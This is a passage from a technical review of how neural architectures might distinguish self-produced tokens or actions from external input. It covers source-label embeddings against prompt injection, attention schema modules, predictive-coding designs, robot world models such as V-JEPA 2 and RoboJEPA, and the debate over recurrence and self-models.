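The number *B* depends on the source $r_i$ of the attending token and the source $r_j$ of the token it attends to. A value of −5 would divide the second token's attention weight, relative to that of an unaffected token, by about 150. Before the second stage of training, the researchers set *B* to a strongly negative value wherever assistant or user tokens attend to untrusted text.

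Attacks on the finished models almost never succeeded, but the labels in training were unrealistically precise. They marked only the planted instruction as untrusted and treated the document around it as trusted. An email program wouldn't be able to locate the planted instruction, and if it marked the whole email as untrusted, the model might have trouble reading the email. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to obey a source label, but weaker evidence that the labels available in practice would be enough to prevent these attacks.

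Other designs mark a token's source by its place in the input. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) puts each role in its own parallel stream, with separate streams for the model's output and its thinking. In their study of role separation, Wang and colleagues changed tokens' position IDs, which gave the model a clearer boundary between system and user text.

These methods teach the signal to models that have already finished pretraining or, in some cases, post-training. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a signal during pretraining. Replacing about 10% of the training tokens with plausible but wrong words made the models worse at predicting clean text. Leaving the wrong words out of the training loss undid none of this damage, because the models still read those words as context. Adding a learned "unreliable" vector to the wrong words' embeddings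 undid 39% of the damage in GPT-2 and 41% in SmolLM2.

The flag changes what the model infers from a token without hiding the token, which is close to what a separate symbol for do(*x*) would have to achieve. But the researchers knew exactly which words were wrong, and the flag recorded errors, not who wrote each token.

Yuan and colleagues also found that model-written text can be a misleading context. They let a model continue a human text for 32 tokens and then returned to the original. The first human word after the break was harder to predict than it was after 32 random tokens. A generated word only has to fit the text before it. Normally the model then writes a continuation that fits that word too, but here the human text that followed had not been written to fit it. The researchers did not test whether flagging generated text would reduce the problem.

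### What a mark for the model's own words would need

The designs differ in which sources they can tell apart.

| Design | How the source enters | Sources with their own label |
|---|---|---|
| ISE (Wu and colleagues) | Learned offset on the embedding | System, user, data, model output |
| ASIDE (Zverev and colleagues) | Fixed rotation of the embedding | Instructions, data |
| AIR (Kariyappa and Suh) | Learned offset in every block | Instructions, data, model output |
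| Provenance-Aware Transformers (Zhang and colleagues) | Learned offset on the embedding, plus a change to attention in every layer | System, model output, user and trusted data, untrusted data |

ASIDE has only two labels, so the model's own words must share one of them with somebody else's. Zverev and colleagues suggest further transformations for further roles but leave them to future work. Rotating pairs of numbers cannot produce three versions of a word that are all perpendicular, because a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. Groups of four numbers can:

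$$\begin{aligned}
\text{instruction:}\quad & (a, b, c, d)\\
\text{data:}\quad & (-b, a, -d, c)\\
\text{own output:}\quad & (-c, d, a, -b)
\end{aligned}$$

Any two of these vectors are perpendicular, and all three have the same length. This extension is untested.

The software would also have to supply the right labels. If it labels everything in the assistant's turn as the model's output, including prefills, the model learns no more from the label than from the header. Zhang and colleagues reserve their "self" label for tokens the assistant has generated. If the software recorded which tokens were sampled, it could give them that label and give prefills a different one. The model could then distinguish a sentence it had sampled from the same sentence typed by a person. This label would be much closer to an efference copy, because it would originate in producing the token. But many chat services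 receive the whole conversation again as plain text with each request, so the software would have to keep its record between requests.

Training is probably the harder part. Wu and colleagues included a label for output partly because a model's replies can contain instructions that matter later in a conversation. But they trained and tested their models only on conversations that ended with the first reply, so the models never had to use the label on an earlier message of their own. The replies in the fine-tuning data came from existing datasets, so during training the label never marked words the model itself had chosen.

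To make the label mean "words I chose", developers could train a model on its own samples, mix in prefills under a different label, and set tasks whose correct answer depends on which words the model chose. Zhang and colleagues similarly built their injection data so that the right response depended on the source of a text, not its content. The training would also have to show the model how its guesses turned out, as counterfactual teaching does. Some chat models form a self-index without a built-in label, so a fair test would give an ordinary transformer the same training and check whether the label adds anything.

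## Adding a module that models the network's own attention

Another proposed addition is a module that learns to predict and adjust the network's attention, giving the network information about its own processing. Networks with such a module have done better in some experiments, especially on cooperative tasks, but few of the studies rule out simpler explanations such as extra capacity. Unlike a source label, the module can't indicate who produced a token.

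The idea comes from attention schema theory, which Graziano (2022) presents as an explanation of consciousness in *A conceptual framework for consciousness*. According to the theory, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, much as it keeps a rough model of the body's posture to control movement. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) connect this in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* to the control engineering principle that a good controller contains a model of what it controls. A brain without the model could still pay attention, but would control its attention less well. Under the theory, people who say they are aware of something are also describing the contents of this model. Engineers can test whether such a model improves the control of attention without accepting this account of awareness.

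Transformers already have attention, but *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, lists a descriptive model of that attention as a separate requirement. An attention head computes its weights, uses them once and passes on only the weighted sum of the values. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the values 10 and 0 give 9, and so do equal weights on 10 and 8, so later layers can't always recover from the sum where the head attended. The key-value cache doesn't store the weights either. Real value vectors contain many numbers, some of which may encode the vector's position, so a transformer could learn to represent where its attention went, though the standard design doesn't require it to.

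### When a model of attention helps

The simplest evidence comes from a ball-catching game that Wilterson and Graziano devised in 2021. A ball falls through a grid of random noise. The agent moves a noise-free window to follow the ball and moves a paddle to catch it. Wilterson and Graziano gave the agent a built-in display of the window's position and found that the agent needed this display to control the window.

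Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, replaced the display with a black square that the agent could move freely. Judging by its rewards, the trained agent caught the ball in 93% of trials, compared with 49% when the researchers randomised the square's moves and 94% for an agent with the built-in display. The square did not copy the window's movements exactly, but it carried information about where the window was. A separate network located the window 60% of the time from the picture alone and 81% of the time with the square added. An agent can therefore learn a rough attention schema without having one built in.

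The square helped most at intermediate noise levels. When noise filled every pixel outside the window, the window was obvious and the agent hardly needed the square. Piefke and colleagues had also removed the 2021 agent's memory of earlier frames, so the square may have helped partly by storing information between steps.

### Wiring a schema into attention

Liu and colleagues applied the idea to the kind of attention that transformers use. Their agents see a picture divided into patches. Attention gives the patches weights *A*, combines their values *V* and returns a vector *u*. A small recurrent network, which carries a state *s* from one step to the next, serves as the schema. In simplified notation, the design is

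$$s_t = \mathrm{GRU}(u_t, s_{t-1}), \qquad u'_t = \big(A_t \circ M(s_t)\big)V_t, \qquad L_{\text{schema}} = \big(\hat u(s_t) - u'_t\big)^2$$

A GRU is a standard type of recurrent network. The module uses the GRU's state to compute a mask *M* of ones and zeros, then multiplies each attention weight by the matching mask entry. For example, a mask of 1, 0 and 1 turns weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.6, 0 and 0.1, so the second patch no longer contributes. The module also uses this state to compute $\hat u$, a prediction of the vector that attention will return after masking, and training penalises errors in that prediction. Because the target is this vector rather than the attention weights, the module learns what attention will return more directly than which patches it will attend to.

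The researchers compared this design with four others, including attention with no control module, in two cooperative games. In one, agents with a limited view had to avoid ghosts, and in the other, two agents cleaned a maze together. Over ten training runs per design, the attention schema did best, but the researchers call its advantage "marginal" and the results preliminary. Attention schema theory predicts that modelling one's own attention also helps in modelling other people's. The researchers did not check whether the module represented the other agents' attention, so the agents may have benefited only from controlling their own.

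### Attention that others can read

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano tested the social prediction more directly in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). They added a version of the same module to a small vision transformer and trained the transformer to sort pictures, for example into golf balls and garbage trucks. Predicting its own attention made up 5% of the training objective.

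They then saved the attention scores of one network, the sender, and shuffled half of them. A second network, the receiver, was trained to tell genuine patterns from shuffled ones, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy. Only the receiver's final layers could change during this training, so it had to rely on what it had learned from sorting pictures.

| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without a schema |
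|---|---|---|
| Sender with a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without a schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

An attention schema made a network somewhat better at judging another network's attention, but it mainly made the network's own attention easier to judge. Farrell and colleagues suggest that learning to predict its own attention made the network's attention more regular.

The mask could produce the same result. It had already set some of the schema networks' scores to zero, while ordinary networks had no mask. These zeros may make shuffling easier to spot, whether or not the sender learned to predict its attention. Testing a network with the mask but without the prediction task would separate the two explanations.

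In a further experiment, two networks coloured the same picture, choosing pixels at the same time without seeing each other's current choice. They shared a reward for newly coloured pixels, and the reward fell when their choices overlapped. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned 2.04 on average, pairs with one schema 1.91 and pairs with none 1.76. In pairs with one schema, the schema network coloured few pixels while its partner coloured more and more. The researchers conclude that the schema network had become easier to predict. But a network that colours few pixels also leaves its partner more room, even if its choices are hard to predict.

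The schema networks sorted pictures no better than ordinary networks, either on the original task or after retraining on a new pair of categories, so their extra capacity doesn't seem to have made them better in general. The extra layers could still help specifically with judging attention patterns.

### Networks that predict their own activations

A simpler kind of self-model leaves attention alone and predicts the network's activations. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained small classifiers, none of them transformers, to recognise handwritten digits, objects in photographs and the sentiment of film reviews. The output layer also had to predict the values *a* of *n* hidden units. The total loss was

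$$L = w_c L_c + \frac{w_s}{n}\,\lVert \hat a - a\rVert^2$$

where $L_c$ is the classification loss and the two weights *w* set the balance. Training can reduce the second term by improving the prediction $\hat a$ or by making the activations themselves easier to predict.

The self-predicting networks ended up simpler. Their final-layer weights were more tightly clustered, and the estimated number of parameters they effectively used was lower in all three tasks, except in a few small networks on the digit task that failed to learn when self-prediction was weighted heavily. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, with a small gain on film reviews. This regularisation, which Premakumar and colleagues call self-regularisation, is the study's main finding.

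The effect may need very little self-knowledge. In the digit and review networks, the output layer takes as input the same hidden layer it has to predict. If it computes $\hat a = Wa$, it can predict perfectly by copying the activations, with *W* equal to the identity matrix. Early in training, when *W* is close to zero, the second term is roughly $w_s\lVert a\rVert^2/n$, an ordinary penalty on large activations. The study compared networks with self-prediction only to networks without it, so it can't show whether a standard penalty would have worked as well.

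The researchers speculate that such networks would cooperate better because others could predict them more easily. The study's networks had no attention schema and never interacted, but *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, by Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, cites the study as if it had demonstrated better cooperation in models with an attention schema.

### Recent versions in transformers

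The most direct recent test in transformers comes from Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*. Their module receives the raw attention scores *Z*, compresses them, replaces the result with the nearest entries in a learned list of patterns, and rebuilds the scores as $\hat Z$. The network then computes its attention weights from both:

$$Z = \frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(Z + \hat Z)$$

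*Q* and *K* hold the queries and keys, and *d* is the number of entries in each key. The training loss is the ordinary task loss plus the reconstruction error and a term for the list of patterns.

If the module reproduced the scores perfectly, the network would compute softmax(2*Z*), which squares every weight and rescales them to add up to one. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. This would only sharpen attention, which an ordinary transformer can learn to do by scaling up its queries. Any further benefit must come from the module's errors, which pull the scores towards familiar patterns. This could make attention less sensitive to noise, but it is also a form of regularisation.

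The module improved accuracy in every image-classification experiment, but by very different amounts. When networks had to switch between two questions about the same pictures of triangles, accuracy rose from 78.7% to 96.7%. On a similar test with handwritten digits it rose from 96.8% to 97.2%, and on eye diseases only from 83.44% to 83.46%. When the researchers added the module to the last layer of DistilBERT, a small language model, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 58.7% to 62.4%, but some of the other gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Every comparison was with a plain transformer, so the gains could come from the module's extra parameters. Saxena and colleagues leave large language models to future work.

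Other recent transformers use self-prediction only in training and run without the predictor afterward. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), an extra network learns to predict the transformer's next hidden state from its current state and the next token. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) uses a similar method, but also stops the prediction loss from directly adjusting the target state, because the states could otherwise become trivially easy to predict. Both methods are meant to make the hidden state a better summary of the text so far. A language model's next state mostly carries information about the text, so learning to predict that state can improve its model of the world without giving it a self-model.

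A large language model might also learn an attention schema without a special module, as the ball-catching agent did. Normandale and colleagues argue that the largest models already monitor and adjust their attention, but they acknowledge that much of the evidence depends on honest self-reports. As a better test, they propose finding an internal variable that seems to represent attention, changing it, and checking whether both the model's priorities and its reports shift as predicted.

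### Capacity or self-knowledge?

*Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (Xie, 2026) includes the controls that most of these studies lack. The agent, a small recurrent network, had to find food and avoid predators in a changing environment. Its extra modules estimated its confidence, predicted its future internal states and divided attention among its three levels. One version of the agent received the modules' outputs as extra inputs that it could ignore, while in another the outputs directly affected its decisions. Each score is an average over 20 training runs.

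| Agent | Food items eaten per death |
|---|---|
| Modules as optional inputs | 0.90 |
| Modules that directly affect decisions | 1.08 |
| Modules trained on random targets | 0.98 |
| No modules | 1.03 |
| No modules, but larger hidden layers | 1.18 |

The agent ignored the modules when it could. Their outputs settled at nearly constant values, and changing the confidence signal had almost no effect on the agent's actions. Connecting the modules to its decisions probably helped (p = 0.06), but the result was not significantly better than having no modules, and the agent with larger layers had the highest average score. The experiment shows that a module can learn to predict a network's states without the network using those predictions. Such a module would not count as a self-model in this report's sense. The experiment is small and its scores vary a lot between runs, so it doesn't show that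 self-monitoring is useless.

A self-model may also help an agent match its confidence to its accuracy, which task scores don't measure. In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025), removing an agent's self-model destroyed this match but left its task performance largely intact.

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) describes a system of 24 components that disables or replaces its own parts and learns to predict the effects. Shuffling the record of which change had which effect raised the prediction error from 0.014 to 0.074, so accuracy depended on the correct pairing and not just on the amount of training. When the system used its predictions to choose repairs, its shortfall from the best possible choice was 32% smaller than when it ignored them. But it did not do significantly better than a system that only remembered the effects of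 its earlier changes. The learned model helped mainly with pairs of components that could stand in for each other, where losing one does little harm but losing both does serious harm.

### Modelling attention without knowing the source

A module that passed all these controls could represent that the network is attending to a sentence, but it still could not represent whether the network wrote it. A transformer processes a sentence under a given header identically whether someone typed it or the model sampled it, so a schema computed from its attention would be in the same state either way.

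A schema could support a narrower self/world distinction, between changes in attention caused by the schema and changes caused by the input. In Liu and colleagues' design, the mask works like a command to the attention layer. The prediction comes from the same state as the mask, so it can account for the mask's effect, much as an animal's brain predicts the sensations its own movements will cause. If attention then differed from the prediction, the input would probably be the cause. But the design uses this mismatch only as a training signal and never passes it to the part that chooses actions.

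## Separating the policy from the world model and feeding actions back

If a system can predict the effects of its own actions, it can attribute anything it didn't predict to something else. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) proposes building this ability into language models. One network would choose actions, and a second would receive a copy of each action and predict its result. Some robots already use world models that take actions as input, with fairly good results. But these models are largely ordinary transformers, and they only compare their predictions with actual results during training.

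### One cycle of the proposed design

In a language model, the same network predicts text and chooses what to write. Rao and colleagues see two problems with this. Rewarding the model for good choices also changes its predictions, so it stops being a faithful model of its data. The model also mixes its actions with its observations, which makes its knowledge harder to reuse in a new task.

Their alternative comes from a theory of the brain called active predictive coding. Rao (2024), in *A sensory–motor theory of the neocortex*, sets out the order of its signals. A policy network reads the current estimate of the state, $\hat s_t$, and chooses an action $a_t$. While the body carries out the action, a copy of it goes to a state network, which is the world model. The state network predicts the next state, and a decoder *D* turns this into the expected sensory input:

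$$a_t = f_a(\hat s_t), \qquad \hat o_{t+1} = D\big(f_s(\hat s_t, a_t)\big), \qquad \varepsilon_{t+1} = o_{t+1} - \hat o_{t+1}$$

The state network corrects its estimate using the last term, the comparator's output, and the policy network chooses the next action based on the corrected estimate.

The design repeats this pair of networks at several levels. On a trip to buy avocados, a high-level action such as "drive to the shop" would set up the lower-level policy that steers the car. In the version for language models, each state network could be a transformer, and actions would include tool calls and memory searches as well as movements. The language model could be one of the state networks, with a policy network choosing its tokens, or a separate component that puts the world model's state into words and leaves physical control to the other networks.

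The separation could also prevent self-delusion, in which a model treats its own guess as evidence. If the policy network's only input is the state estimate, the state network already has everything that influenced the choice of action, so the action adds no information about the hidden state of the world. This works only if the training data came from such a policy, not from an expert who knew more than the state estimate contains.

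*Active Predictive Coding* (Rao, Gklezakos and Sathish, 2022) describes a small two-level version with all of these signals. The model viewed pictures of handwritten digits, clothes and characters through a small window, which its actions moved. It predicted what it would see at each new position and used the prediction error to update its state. When the researchers set the error to zero, which cut the model off from the picture, it generated plausible further parts of the digit.

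However, the pictures never changed, so every change in the view came from the model's own movement. The experiment shows that the loop works, but it didn't require the model to separate changes it caused from external ones. In *Multi-Modal Natural Intelligence through Active Predictive Coding* (Duan, Sathish and colleagues, 2026), the same architecture also navigates to goals and carries out the intent of a sentence. The full system, with large transformers and a memory of past episodes, is still a proposal, and the 2025 paper reports no tests of it.

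### Splitting a shift in a camera image

Suppose a robot's camera image shifts by 10 pixels for every degree the robot turns. The robot turns 5 degrees to the right, so anything that stays still should shift 50 pixels to the left. Meanwhile, someone pushes a cup to the right.

| | Wall | Cup |
|---|---|---|
| Shift that the turn should cause | 50 pixels left | 50 pixels left |
| Shift that the camera records | 50 pixels left | 35 pixels left |
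| Remainder | 0 | 15 pixels right |

The remainder shows that the wall stayed still and the cup moved. If the robot had sent no command and the camera had recorded the same images, the expected shift would be zero, and both the wall and the cup would appear to have moved. *The Sensation Modulating Network* (2026) uses this contrast to test for a self/world distinction. For the same change in a sensor's reading, the remainder should be small when the agent caused the change and large when the world did.

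The robot could also estimate its turn from the image alone, because most of the scene moved together. People seem to use both sources. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) describes a study by Noel and colleagues in which people either steered through a virtual scene with a joystick or were carried through it. Those who were carried, and so had no efference copy, were less certain of their own motion and more often confused it with the motion of objects.

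The body does not always do what it was commanded to do. If the wheels slip and the robot turns only 4 degrees, the wall's remainder is 10 pixels to the right and the cup's is 25. The robot should attribute the 10 pixels they share to its own movement and the other 15 to the cup. It also helps to copy the command the body is executing, which may differ from the one the controller chose. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes a game-playing agent with humanlike delays, whose eight inputs did not show whether its latest choice had taken effect, was still waiting or had been discarded. The designers added the command in progress as a ninth input.

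The remainder is also not quite the same as the external part of the change. If the cup is on a conveyor belt, a good world model will predict its motion and leave no remainder, even though the robot didn't cause that motion. Separating the two requires a second prediction, of what would have happened without the action. Let *x* be the cup's position in the image, *h* the recent frames, and *f*(*h*, *a*) the predicted next position after action *a*. Then

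$$x_{t+1} - x_t = \underbrace{f(h,a) - f(h,0)}_{\text{self-caused}} + \underbrace{f(h,0) - x_t}_{\text{external, expected}} + \underbrace{x_{t+1} - f(h,a)}_{\text{unexpected}}$$

With left as negative, the equation for the cup on the belt is −35 = −50 + 15 + 0, and the equation for the cup that someone pushed without warning is −35 = −50 + 0 + 15. An action-conditioned world model can make both predictions because it accepts any action as input, including no action.

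### A robot arm that plans with predicted images

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a world model of this kind in two stages. In the first, they trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, with no record of anyone's actions. The encoder learned to predict internal representations of hidden parts of the video rather than their pixels, so it could ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

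The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm under human control. This network is a transformer with about 300 million parameters. At each step it receives the encoded frame $z_k$, the arm's position $s_k$ and an action $a_k$, and it predicts the next encoded frame. The main training loss is the distance between the prediction and the real frame:

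$$\lVert P(a_{\le k}, s_{\le k}, z_{\le k}) - z_{k+1} \rVert_1$$

The network has no policy, so the robot chooses actions by searching for ones whose predicted result looks like a given picture of the goal. It samples many possible actions, keeps the best, samples again near those, and after several rounds carries out the first action of the resulting plan. It then takes a new picture and plans again. Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded actions.

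| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

The last task was easier than it sounds, because the robot also received pictures of two intermediate steps. The model was sensitive to the camera's position. It isn't given the mapping between the arm's directions and directions in the image, and it can't always infer that mapping when the robot's base is out of view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

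V-JEPA 2-AC has most of what the camera example requires. But the "action" in its training data is the arm's measured movement between frames, which is closer to a sense of body position than to a copy of a command. The model also compares its predictions with reality only during training. In use, it starts from each new picture and discards the old prediction, along with any evidence that something else moved.

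The newest successor to V-JEPA 2-AC is much larger. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 types of robot, including 6,692 hours of actions. Given only a picture of the final result, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and placed it in 27%. V-JEPA 2-AC had a higher success rate at picking up and placing objects, but it was also given intermediate pictures.

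In simulation, the models learned to predict their own bodies before they learned to predict objects. Control of the arm appeared at around 10²⁰ computing operations of training, avoiding a fixed obstacle at around 10²¹, and pushing an object towards a target at around 10²². In the pushing task, the arm starts and ends in the same pose, so the first picture and the goal differ only in the object's position. A model that can predict only its own arm therefore can't be used to choose the right actions.

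"Own" here means belonging to the robot's body. People or other programs chose the actions in the training data, a planner chooses them in use, and the network receives both in the same form. It can therefore learn which changes the arm causes, but not who decided to move the arm. When the planner looks several steps ahead, the network also receives its earlier predictions as input, with no label to separate them from camera images. Only the surrounding software can distinguish the two.

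*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the hierarchy that Rao and colleagues propose. Each level has its own representation and predicts further ahead than the level below it, and the top level's predictions become goals for the next level down. In a simulated maze with a four-legged walker, using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73%. Like the robot arms, the system searches for actions and has no policy network.

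Its higher levels lost information about a distracting dot that the agent couldn't control, but kept the agent's own position. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to timing, although it resembles a self/world distinction. The dot jumped at random moments, which made it hard to predict far ahead. The higher levels also lost the pose of the walker's legs, which the agent does control, because the legs moved too quickly. They would probably have kept information about a slow, predictable object outside the agent's control.

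### Learning only what the agent can control

Other methods aim directly at the boundary between what an agent can affect and what it can't. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, divide the state of the world into a part *s* that the agent can influence, or that affects its control, and a part *e* that never interacts with it. The two parts change independently:

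$$T(s', e' \mid s, e, a) = T(s' \mid s, a)\; T_e(e' \mid e)$$

For a driver on a divided motorway, the cars on the other side are part of *e*. A model that predicts the whole scene would have to learn to predict those cars too.

An inverse model avoids this because it is trained to infer an action from the situations before and after it. The cars across the divider don't help with that, so training does not reward an encoder with limited capacity for representing them.

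But looking only one step ahead can leave out too much. Suppose an agent in a long corridor can move left, move right or stay. An encoder that kept only the remainder of the agent's position after division by three could still solve the one-step task, since moving right always raises the remainder by one (with 2 going back to 0). But it would confuse square 0 with square 3. Lamb and colleagues therefore ask for the first action on a route to a situation several steps away. To get from square 0 to square 3 in three steps, the agent must start by moving right, while a return to square 0 in three steps could start with any of the three actions, so the encoder has to tell the two squares apart. Lamb and colleagues proved that their method finds the complete controllable state under certain assumptions, but *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) showed that it can fail when the dynamics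 are periodic, meaning that the agent can return to a state only after certain numbers of steps.

Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, combined one-step action prediction with an ordinary world model. Their system has an encoder, a forward model *g* that predicts the next encoded state, and an inverse model *h* that recovers the action:

$$L = \lVert g(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert h(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t \rVert^2$$

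The second term also prevents the encoder from giving every image the same code, which would make prediction trivial.

They tested this on pictures of moving dots. When the agent controlled one dot and another moved at random, the learned representation varied along two main directions, just enough to encode the controlled dot's position, and left out the other dot. With two dots under independent control, it varied along four. In a similar test with a triangle that the agent could move but not rotate, images decoded from the representation showed a blur in place of the triangle, because the encoder had dropped its orientation. The networks learned a fairly accurate map of positions rather than the remainder trick, which would also satisfy both terms of the loss.

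When used for planning, the method matched a leading alternative on three two-dimensional tasks and beat it 84% to 59% on picking up and moving a cube. Ivashkov and colleagues note that it fails when different actions have the same visible effect, and that it might keep an uncontrollable object whose movements happen to coincide with the agent's actions in the training data.

These methods draw a self/world boundary by leaving out much of the world. That saves capacity, but a robot that doesn't represent a passer-by can't notice that the passer-by has moved. Lamb and colleagues' definition partly avoids this problem because it counts anything that can block the robot as relevant. A comparator has to represent more of the world than that, because it can't report the external part of a change without representing it.

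### Language models as a limiting case

Dubois (2026), in the opinion paper *From Tokens to States*, argues that language models already belong to the same family as these systems. A world model in general has a set of states, a set of actions and a rule *T* for what happens next. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the only kind of action is to append a token, and the rule is

$$T(s, a) = s \cdot a$$

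where the dot means "followed by". If the state is "the cat" and the action is "sat", the next state is "the cat sat". The network itself supplies the policy, which is the probability of each possible next token.

This embedding is correct, but it proves little, because a program that chose words at random would fit it too. Dubois cites stronger evidence from findings about what networks represent internally, such as the board inside Othello-GPT.

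The embedding also shows why the self/world distinction is hard to see in language models. Under the rule *T*, the text always ends with the token that the action appended, so a comparator at this level would never find a mismatch between the predicted and actual result. User messages and tool results are also appended tokens, and the formula has no way to record that someone else chose them. Dubois describes a language model as both the simulator of the world and the agent.

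He then describes a series of steps from next-token prediction to a full world model, and what each one costs.

| What the model predicts | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Several tokens at once | Almost nothing: the same text and the same transformer, with a few extra outputs |
| A summary of the text to come | Very little: some extra preparation of the data |
| Its own next internal state | Some of the fit between transformers and the task, which are best suited to discrete tokens |
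| The next state of the world after an action | Internet-scale data, and certainty about the right architecture |

The last step is by far the largest. Dubois estimates that about 10¹³ tokens of text are available for training, compared with about 10⁹ examples that record a situation, an action and the result.

The robot models suggest that this loss is smaller than Dubois thinks. The first stage of V-JEPA 2's training used no actions, and V-JEPA 2-AC used recorded movements of a real arm, so Dubois is wrong to say that V-JEPA 2 gets around the shortage by treating each change between frames as an implicit action. V-JEPA 2-AC needed less than 62 hours of these recordings because the encoder had already learned so much from ordinary video. The doubt about architecture also looks weaker since RoboJEPA, a transformer that predicts continuous vectors and whose errors fell predictably with more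 computing power, up to 8 billion parameters. Each image patch's vector is still continuous, although Dubois regards cutting images into patches as a way of making them discrete.

### The case for one ordinary transformer

If transformers can serve as world models, the separate networks may be unnecessary. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that a single model trained to predict sequences can learn both jobs. Write an agent's history as alternating observations *o* and actions *a*. The probability of the whole history is then

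$$p(o_1)\prod_t \underbrace{p(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, a_{<t})}_{\text{policy}}\; \underbrace{p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t}, a_{\le t})}_{\text{world model}}$$

A transformer that learns to predict every item in a sequence of actions and observations learns a policy at the action positions and a world model at the observation positions. Each action is in the context when the model predicts the next observation, so the action can serve as an efference copy without any special connection.

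Several systems rely on this. RoboJEPA reads one flat sequence of image, action and position tokens, on which Zholus and colleagues impose little structure beyond the order of the tokens. The world model in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) uses the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) goes further by having one network generate both a robot's next actions and a future camera frame, with each action as a single token.

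This is a strong case against the claim that transformers need a dedicated efference-copy pathway, but separation may still be useful. A robot with a separate world model can take on a new task by changing only the goal or the policy, as V-JEPA 2-AC does, while retraining a combined network might damage its predictions. Rao and colleagues say that separation helped their earlier model transfer between tasks. A fair test would train a combined and a separated network with the same data and computing power, then change the task and measure how well each performs it and whether its old predictions get worse.

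The argument for one transformer also depends on training the model to predict results as well as actions. Chat models that use tools have the right kind of history, in which each command is followed by its output. But post-training usually teaches them to predict only the assistant's messages, so it mostly trains the policy half of the formula. Developers could train them to predict tool output too, using transcripts they already have.

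## Whether missing recurrence prevents a self-model

An ordinary transformer's lack of an internal loop does not prove that it cannot keep a model of itself, although this is a common argument. Without a loop, a transformer can update a hidden quantity only a limited number of times before it has to write something down. But many self-models would need few updates, and a language model can write out intermediate results and read them back. Experiments on Claude have found multi-step reasoning that never appears in the text and some signs of self-monitoring, though it is less clear that Claude uses those signs.

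### The argument and its history

In a recurrent network, later stages of processing feed back into earlier ones, so the network can carry a state forward and keep revising it. According to the argument from missing recurrence, a self-model needs recurrence because it has to follow the system's own processing as that processing changes. Within one pass through a transformer, information moves only from the first block to the last.

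The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache raise a version of the argument in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses to a study of Claude. They cite Douglas Hofstadter's idea that a self develops through a "strange loop", in which a system repeatedly models its own processes. They write that language models seem at first sight to lack such a loop, but they give two reasons to doubt this. Successive layers can act as successive steps in time, and each word a model writes becomes part of its next input.

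In 2023, Chalmers listed six things that consciousness might require and that language models of the time seemed to lack: biology, senses and a body, world models and self-models, recurrent processing, a global workspace (a limited store that makes information available to many processes at once), and unified agency. He thought it reasonable to give each at least a one-in-three chance of being necessary, and put the chance that those models were conscious under 10%.

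Self-models and recurrence are separate entries on this list. Chalmers judged the self-models of the time to be especially limited, but he did not attribute this to missing recurrence. His worry about recurrence was that feedforward systems, which have no loops, lack persistent internal states. He also noted that language models have a limited form of recurrence, because their outputs are fed back as inputs.

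*From cacophony to hierarchy* (September 2026) argues that the verdict depends on which level of description matters for consciousness. Its illustrative estimates for current language models range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8 under different assumptions. The level matters for recurrence because a loop and a stack of layers can compute the same function while differing in their physical causal structure. That difference may be important for consciousness, but a functional self-model depends only on what the system represents and how it uses those representations.

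### How many updates fit in one pass

A transformer's states persist in the key-value cache, but later positions can use them only in higher blocks. Each attention step in a chain of influence through internal states therefore moves up at least one block, so a network of *L* blocks allows at most *L* such steps, however long the text is.

Suppose a model has to update a number as it reads a list of digits. The number starts at 7. For each digit, the model squares the number, adds the digit and keeps only the last two digits of the result.

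| Digit read | Calculation | Hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7² + 3 = 52 | 52 |
| 5 | 52² + 5 = 2709 | 09 |
| 2 | 9² + 2 = 83 | 83 |
| 6 | 83² + 6 = 6895 | 95 |

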